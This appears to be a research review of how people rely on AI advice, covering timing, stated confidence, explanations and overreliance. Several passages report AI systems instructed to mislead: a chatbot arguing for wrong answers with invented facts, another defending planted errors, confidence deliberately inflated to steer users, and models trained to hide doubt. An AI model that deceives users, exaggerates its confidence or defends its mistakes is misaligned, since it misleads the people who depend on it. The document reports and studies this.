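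| AI | Accuracy with concurrent advice | Accuracy with sequential advice | Percentile of inferred strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (below human accuracy) | 57% | 56% | 97th |
| B (about human accuracy) | 62% | 61% | 87th |
| C (above human accuracy) | 68% | 65% | 92nd |

People switched more when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when they had one of the more accurate AIs. The model inferred the same pattern of switching under concurrent advice that the researchers observed under sequential advice. This is good evidence that the method works, although the model somewhat underestimated how much the advice helped.

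### How close to optimal people came

Steyvers and Kumar overstate the result when they conclude from this that people's strategies are effective and not substantially different from optimal ones. Tejeda and colleagues calculated the percentiles by comparing the average strategy with policies whose switching probabilities they drew at random. Many random policies are absurd, such as ignoring a high-confidence AI when unsure and following a low-confidence one when certain, so a strategy can beat most of them without being close to optimal.

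In the 100-case example, the selective person who scores 86.2 beats about 94 percent of policies with randomly drawn $a$ and $b$, yet falls almost six points short of perfect choice. Always following the AI, which takes no judgement, beats about 73 percent of them. Tejeda and colleagues' policies had twelve switching probabilities for each AI. With that many, the scores of random policies cluster more closely around the average, so a high rank is easier to get.

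In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, a companion study with 132 participants, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) used a harder benchmark. They counted an image as correct if either the person or the AI got it right, and reported that people came close to this upper bound. But with AIs B and C, people performed much like the AI alone. If both descriptions hold, the upper bound for those AIs was only a little above the AI's own accuracy, so using its advice selectively could have improved accuracy only slightly.

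Tejeda and colleagues found the same thing in the main experiment, where people using either of the two better AIs did only about as well as that AI alone. They still call this complementarity because they define it as doing at least as well as both the person alone and the AI alone. By the usual definition, only the results with AI A qualify, and these are the experiment's most convincing evidence of appropriate reliance. Blindly following an AI that is less accurate than oneself lowers accuracy, so people who improved with A must have been choosing when to follow it.

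The experimental conditions also favoured appropriate reliance. Both papers point out that most people are expert at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they are guessing, and that feedback after each trial taught participants what the AI could do. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues add that having to state their confidence may have prompted participants to think carefully. Steyvers and Kumar acknowledge that simple laboratory tasks may need little learning, and that users of complex industrial or military systems may instead follow the AI indiscriminately.

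### Conversational models

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice a mistake. The chatbot usually replies with a fluent argument, in much the same confident tone whether it is right or wrong. The user may not find out whether it was right until months later, if at all.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer to a question they had been unsure about. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation.

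The model won the fifth argument 95 percent of the time if it had always been right before, 80 percent if it had been right half the time, and 61 percent if it had always been wrong. Students had learned something from its record, but even the model that had always been wrong won more often than the 40 percent expected by chance. Students' accuracy on that question was 51 percent before the conversation and 47 percent after it, while their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent.

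Jones and colleagues report that, across the four experiments, people with feedback followed helpful models 67 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 21 percent. People without feedback followed helpful models 38 percent of the time and unhelpful ones 48 percent, so they did not rely less on the model that was always wrong.

This seems to contradict Steyvers and Kumar's claim that people can adjust their reliance without feedback, by checking the AI against cases where they are confident of their own answer. But the first two experiments made that check useless. The student had answered each of the first four questions confidently, two correctly and two wrongly, so a model that was always right and a model that was always wrong each agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. The check may still work in fields where confident people are usually right, but it fails where people are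 confidently mistaken, which is also where they most need advice.

The experiment also exposes a problem with the definition of overreliance. When a model that had been right four times out of four argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation, it persuaded 96 percent of students. Judged case by case, that is overreliance, but an unsure student who believes an adviser with a perfect record is making a reasonable bet. These persuasion rates also don't apply directly to ordinary chatbots, because the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts.

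### Measuring reliance in a conversation

The standard measures assume one piece of advice and one answer. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that this assumption fails for language models. A user may take an argument from the reply but reject its recommendation, or let an early suggestion shape their later questions. Many requests, such as those for career advice, have no agreed right answer.

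Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking how much of the model's text users keep in their work, whether they check sources, and whether they achieve their goal. They would define overreliance as relying on the model and not getting the desired outcome. This definition doesn't distinguish bad advice from bad luck, since a patient who follows sound medical advice and fails to recover would count as overreliant. They also concede that there is still little direct evidence of harm from overreliance on language models, partly because good measures are lacking.

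Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, measured reliance by how similar the user's text was to the advice. In their first study, 200 people planned four events, such as a camping trip, and could ask for a plan written by GPT-4. They asked for it 81 percent of the time, and 53 percent of the resulting plans were more than 80 percent similar to the AI's. The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each AI plan. That step appeared in 15 percent of the plans written with the advice and 30 percent of those written without it. Plans written with the advice were otherwise more complete, covering 55 percent of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27 percent for the others. People chose whether to ask for advice, so both differences may be partly due to who asked.

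Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, looked for signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard activity. They planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded 77 people using it to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. They found five patterns:

- People who kept more of the errors in the trip task pasted text five or six times a minute, usually without editing it. Those who kept fewer pasted one to three times and often revised the result.
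- People who kept fewer errors tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot.
- In the ranking task, the more reliant users went back to the chatbot for each item, while the less reliant read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
- In the summary task, the more reliant users moved large blocks of text, while the less reliant corrected individual words and phrases.
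- Some highly reliant users paused and questioned the chatbot's ranking, then accepted it anyway.

The last pattern is the most interesting because doubt alone did not protect these users. But it comes from only nine people, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to defend its errors. Pasting is also a weak predictor, since anyone who pastes a whole answer keeps its errors almost automatically. Participants had 15 minutes per task and knew they might be paid less if they did not use the chatbot, so they probably relied on it more than they would have by choice.

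Experiments that only plant errors in the AI's advice can't detect underreliance, the rejection of good advice. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes underreliance as understudied and potentially as harmful as overreliance. It also does more harm as models improve. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians fell short of perfect choice between their own answers and the AI's mostly because they didn't adopt correct answers from the AI.

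Steyvers and Kumar's optimism is justified where people can judge the case themselves and soon learn whether they were right. A radiologist who gets biopsy results within days is in roughly that position, but someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar legal problem is not. Expertise helps, but it doesn't guarantee that people will rely on advice only when it is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice in only about 40 percent of cases, whether or not it came with an explanation. The physicians did better, at 64.6 percent, but their results varied with how they read CORA's citations. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for CORA's wrong answer in the citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a citation supported it.

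## How timing, stated confidence and explanations affect decisions

The information that comes with advice can affect whether people follow it, as the physicians' use of CORA's citations shows. The third challenge in Steyvers and Kumar's article is deciding what information to include and when to show the advice.

### When the advice appears

Steyvers and Kumar distinguish four timings for AI advice. Concurrent advice appears with the problem, sequential advice appears after the person gives a first answer, on-demand advice appears only if the person asks for it, and delayed advice appears after a wait.

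Sequential, on-demand and delayed advice all give people a chance to think before the AI's answer influences them. The evidence on whether this makes decisions more accurate is mixed. In a 2019 study by Green and Chen, which the article cites, people who received sequential advice were more accurate than people working alone. That comparison shows that the advice helped, but not whether its timing mattered. Tejeda and colleagues compared sequential with concurrent advice and found no difference in overall accuracy.

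The article cites Park and colleagues (2019), who found that delaying advice can improve accuracy. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) showed the advice immediately but varied how long people had to consider it, and people with more time caught more of the AI's errors. Time to think may therefore matter more than when the advice appears. On-demand advice has the least evidence behind it. It requires people to judge whether the AI is likely to know better than they do, and Steyvers and Kumar call for more research on how people make that judgement.

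Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested all four timings in one experiment. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw them only after giving their own answer, clicking a button, or waiting 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three designs "cognitive forcing functions" because they push people to think about the advice instead of accepting it out of habit.

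| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance without raising overall accuracy. People seem to have rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice, so the gain and the loss nearly cancelled out. By a rough calculation from these averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72 percent of the time if they saw the advice at once, but only about 67 percent of the time with a forcing design. That five-point drop could be due to chance.

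People resisted wrong advice better with the designs they trusted and liked less, although average trust and liking did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and immediate advice. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others, the share rose only from 3 to 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

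### Calibration and discrimination

A designer can tell people how confident the AI is in each answer instead of slowing them down. How useful this is depends on the calibration and discrimination of the AI's stated confidence.

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. An AI is well calibrated if it is right on 75 percent of the questions where it states 75 percent confidence. A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, then average the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the number of answers in it:

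$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

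Suppose three AIs each get 70 of the same 100 questions right, and a person has a 65 percent chance of getting each question right. The last column gives the highest score the person could expect by using each AI's confidence to decide when to follow it.

| AI | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 70 |
| Graded | 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 | 77.5 |
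| Inflated | 95% on its 70 right answers, 85% on its 30 wrong ones | 0.29 | 1.00 | 89.5 |

The flat AI is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a person decide when to follow it. The inflated AI is potentially the most useful despite its poor calibration, because a person could learn to reject every answer it gives with 85 percent confidence. But someone who took its stated confidence at face value would follow it every time and score 70. Discrimination therefore limits how much a person can gain from an AI's confidence, and calibration affects whether they need to learn the AI's record first.

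### Showing people the AI's confidence

The example assumes that the person does equally well on the questions where the AI is unsure. If they were right on only half of those, the graded AI's confidence would not help them. Something similar happened in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020). Its 72 participants used census data, such as age and occupation, to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They gave their own answer first, then chose between it and the AI's. The AI was right on 75 percent of these cases and people on 65 percent.

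Participants who saw the AI's confidence followed its advice more often when that confidence was above 80 percent, while those who didn't see it followed the advice about equally often at every level. Seeing the AI's confidence did not make people's final answers more accurate. The cases where the AI was unsure were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence, so rejecting its advice in those cases did not improve their accuracy.

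In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked whether the effect of showing an AI's confidence depends on how good the AI is. They had 135 people classify distorted photographs and then revise their answers with advice from one of three networks. Some participants saw all 16 categories shaded according to the network's confidence, while others saw only its top choice.

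Showing the network's confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14 percent when the network was more accurate than people, and lowered them by 23 percent when it was less accurate. For someone who would otherwise be right 60 percent of the time, that is a gain of about three percentage points or a loss of about six. Showing confidence had no significant effect for the network of intermediate accuracy.

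The weakest network had the largest calibration error, and Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that this misled the people who used it. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of calibration from that of accuracy. The shaded display also showed the network's second and third choices, which may have given people more wrong answers to switch to.

### Overstating confidence on purpose

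Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that making an AI appear more confident than it was improved people's final accuracy and confidence across four tasks with images, text and tables, even when the original confidence figures were well calibrated. They used data from thousands of interactions to train a model that predicts how people respond to advice, then used it to work out how to alter the AI's stated confidence so that people's final answers would improve. The earlier results, by contrast, seem to favour showing confidence only when it is accurate.

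This can happen if people discount an AI's stated confidence. Suppose a person treats the graded AI's 90 percent as 60 percent. They keep their own answers throughout and score 65. If the AI displayed 99 percent instead, and the person treated that as 80 percent, they would follow it on those 50 questions and score 77.5. The person's estimate of the AI's accuracy would be closer to the truth, even though the displayed figure would be less accurate.

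Honest communication could therefore mean giving people accurate figures or leaving them with accurate beliefs, and these aims can conflict. The case for accurate figures is stronger outside an experiment. If an AI exaggerates its confidence to offset the average user's discounting, it misleads users who take the figure literally. A doctor may also need the real probability for another purpose, such as deciding whether a biopsy is worth the risk. Users who discover the exaggeration may discount the AI even more. Higher confidence in the final answer is a benefit only if the answer has become correspondingly more accurate.

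Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues warn in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026) that exaggerated confidence can be harmful when stakes are high. Their 184 participants solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice that a simulated AI gave with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answers. The AI was right on half of the puzzles. Advice improved accuracy by 20 points when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but by only 2 points when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence.

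Fregosi and colleagues compared cases where the AI's stated confidence matched whether its answer was right with cases where it didn't. They call this a comparison of calibrated and miscalibrated confidence, but calibration is a property of many answers together. A perfectly calibrated AI that states 90 percent confidence is still wrong one time in ten. Their results show that people follow confident advice even when it is wrong, but not that exaggerated confidence would be harmful if right answers still received higher confidence than wrong ones. The two sets of puzzles may also have differed in difficulty, since every participant saw the same advice on the same puzzles.

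### What people infer from a language model's wording

Language models usually don't display a confidence figure, so people have to infer a model's confidence from its text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, including Kumar, measured how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The 301 participants read either multiple-choice answers from GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 or trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

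The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

| Model | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
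| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

These estimates come from people who read the models' ordinary explanations. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two columns the "discrimination gap". They also found a "calibration gap", meaning that people's estimates matched the models' accuracy less well than the models' own confidence did. People mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their calibration error was about 0.29, and it was almost the same whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

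The amount of overestimation partly reflects the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions the models were unsure about, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. People who expected the models to be as accurate as on ordinary questions would have overestimated them here. But the choice of questions would not stop people from telling good answers from bad ones, so it doesn't explain why they were poor at it.

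A second experiment varied the length of the explanations and the confidence they expressed, using openings such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". People were more confident when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence.

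To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the trials where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, and both gaps were narrower in these trials. No participant used a system that consistently matched its wording to its confidence, so this was a simulation. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions. As in the census experiment, people could recognise a doubtful answer but did not have a better one.

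The three models are now old, and the figures may not hold for current ones. The effect of length may last longer because it comes from how people read. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain how training may have made the problem worse. Developers often train models on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer answers that sound confident. A model may therefore learn not to express doubt even when its internal probabilities indicate that it is likely wrong.

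Further training can improve both the calibration and the discrimination of the confidence a model states in words. Steyvers and Peters report that these improvements carry over to some other subjects and question formats, but that a model trained to state its confidence in one answer does not become better at choosing which of two questions it is more likely to get right. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained to express doubt about trivia answers will do so reliably elsewhere.

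### Why explanations can fail

Steyvers and Kumar report mixed results for feature attributions, explanations that show which parts of the input contributed most to a prediction. An explanation should help more than a confidence score because it gives the person something to check. For example, a doctor who can see that a program diagnosed pneumonia from a mark in the corner of an X-ray should reject the diagnosis. In a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, however, adding feature attributions improved joint performance no more than showing the AI's confidence alone. They made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

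Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely analyse each explanation, because that takes effort. In their account, people instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation improves that impression. Zhang and colleagues also found that feature attributions did not make people more selective, but this is weak evidence because only nine participants saw them.

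Language models can now explain an answer by showing their reasoning instead of listing features. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw only GPT-5's answers, and others also saw summaries of its reasoning. The summaries increased trust but did not improve scores, which averaged 6.18 without them and 6.11 with them. Both groups thought they had solved about eight problems.

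Participants who saw a full reasoning trace scored only 5.46. The longer trace may not have caused the loss, because Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, to produce it. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may still have reasoned or written differently. These participants also had to press a button to see the final answer.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the value of an explanation varied by task. They first gave 27 students visual puzzles in which a pattern has a missing piece. The students' accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 percent when they saw the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8 percent.

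On LSAT questions, explanations helped considerably. Eighty students, in four groups of 20, used an AI that was right on six questions out of ten:

| Information shown | Accuracy | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
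| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students also caught more of the AI's errors when they saw its explanations, so the explanations did more than persuade. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem better than a visual one. The probabilities may have helped little because the AI was often very confident in its wrong LSAT answers. But the two tasks also used different models, so the kind of task may not explain the difference.

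The 24-point gain also needs replication. In a study with more than 180 people in each group, Fernandes and colleagues found no benefit from GPT-5's reasoning summaries on similar problems. A summary of a model's reasoning may be less useful than an explanation written for a reader, but the different results could also come from the small groups in the study that found the gain, or from the particular ten questions.

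### Other ways to help

Steyvers and Kumar recommend explanations that inform people rather than persuade them. An informative explanation should make right advice easier to accept, as the AI's explanations did on the LSAT questions, and also make wrong advice easier to reject. It could show cases that the AI treats as similar to the current one. A doctor could then see whether the AI had compared a scan with scans of the right disease.

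Another approach is to give an explanation without a recommendation. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina argued in 2022 that people may think more carefully if the AI points out relevant information but leaves the conclusion to them. The full-trace condition in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment was similar in that people saw the reasoning before the answer. Its results were discouraging, but the change of model makes them hard to interpret, and a long trace may reveal the conclusion anyway.

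Steyvers and Kumar also want the AI to adapt to the time and attention people have. A doctor with two minutes may ignore a detailed explanation because it doesn't seem worth the time and effort to read. Psychological models of how people allocate effort could predict when this will happen, and the AI could then show less. The AI could also give people feedback on how they make decisions. Steyvers and Kumar cite experiments by Frederick Callaway and colleagues in which such feedback led people to adopt better strategies.

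A simpler kind of adaptation uses the AI's confidence to decide whose answer to accept. Cohen and colleagues tested such a rule on data from 20 students who had seen the AI's probabilities in a second set of visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top choice had a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the student's. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 percent. They applied the rule after the experiment, so it still needs a test with new participants.

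Finally, people could question the AI in ordinary language instead of receiving one fixed explanation. Steyvers and Kumar cite a 2019 study in which pathologists who could refine an AI's search for similar images rated it more useful for diagnosis and trusted it more. These ratings don't show that their diagnoses improved. Questioning a chatbot may also fail to prevent overreliance if the chatbot defends its mistakes, as happened with some of the users Liu and colleagues observed.
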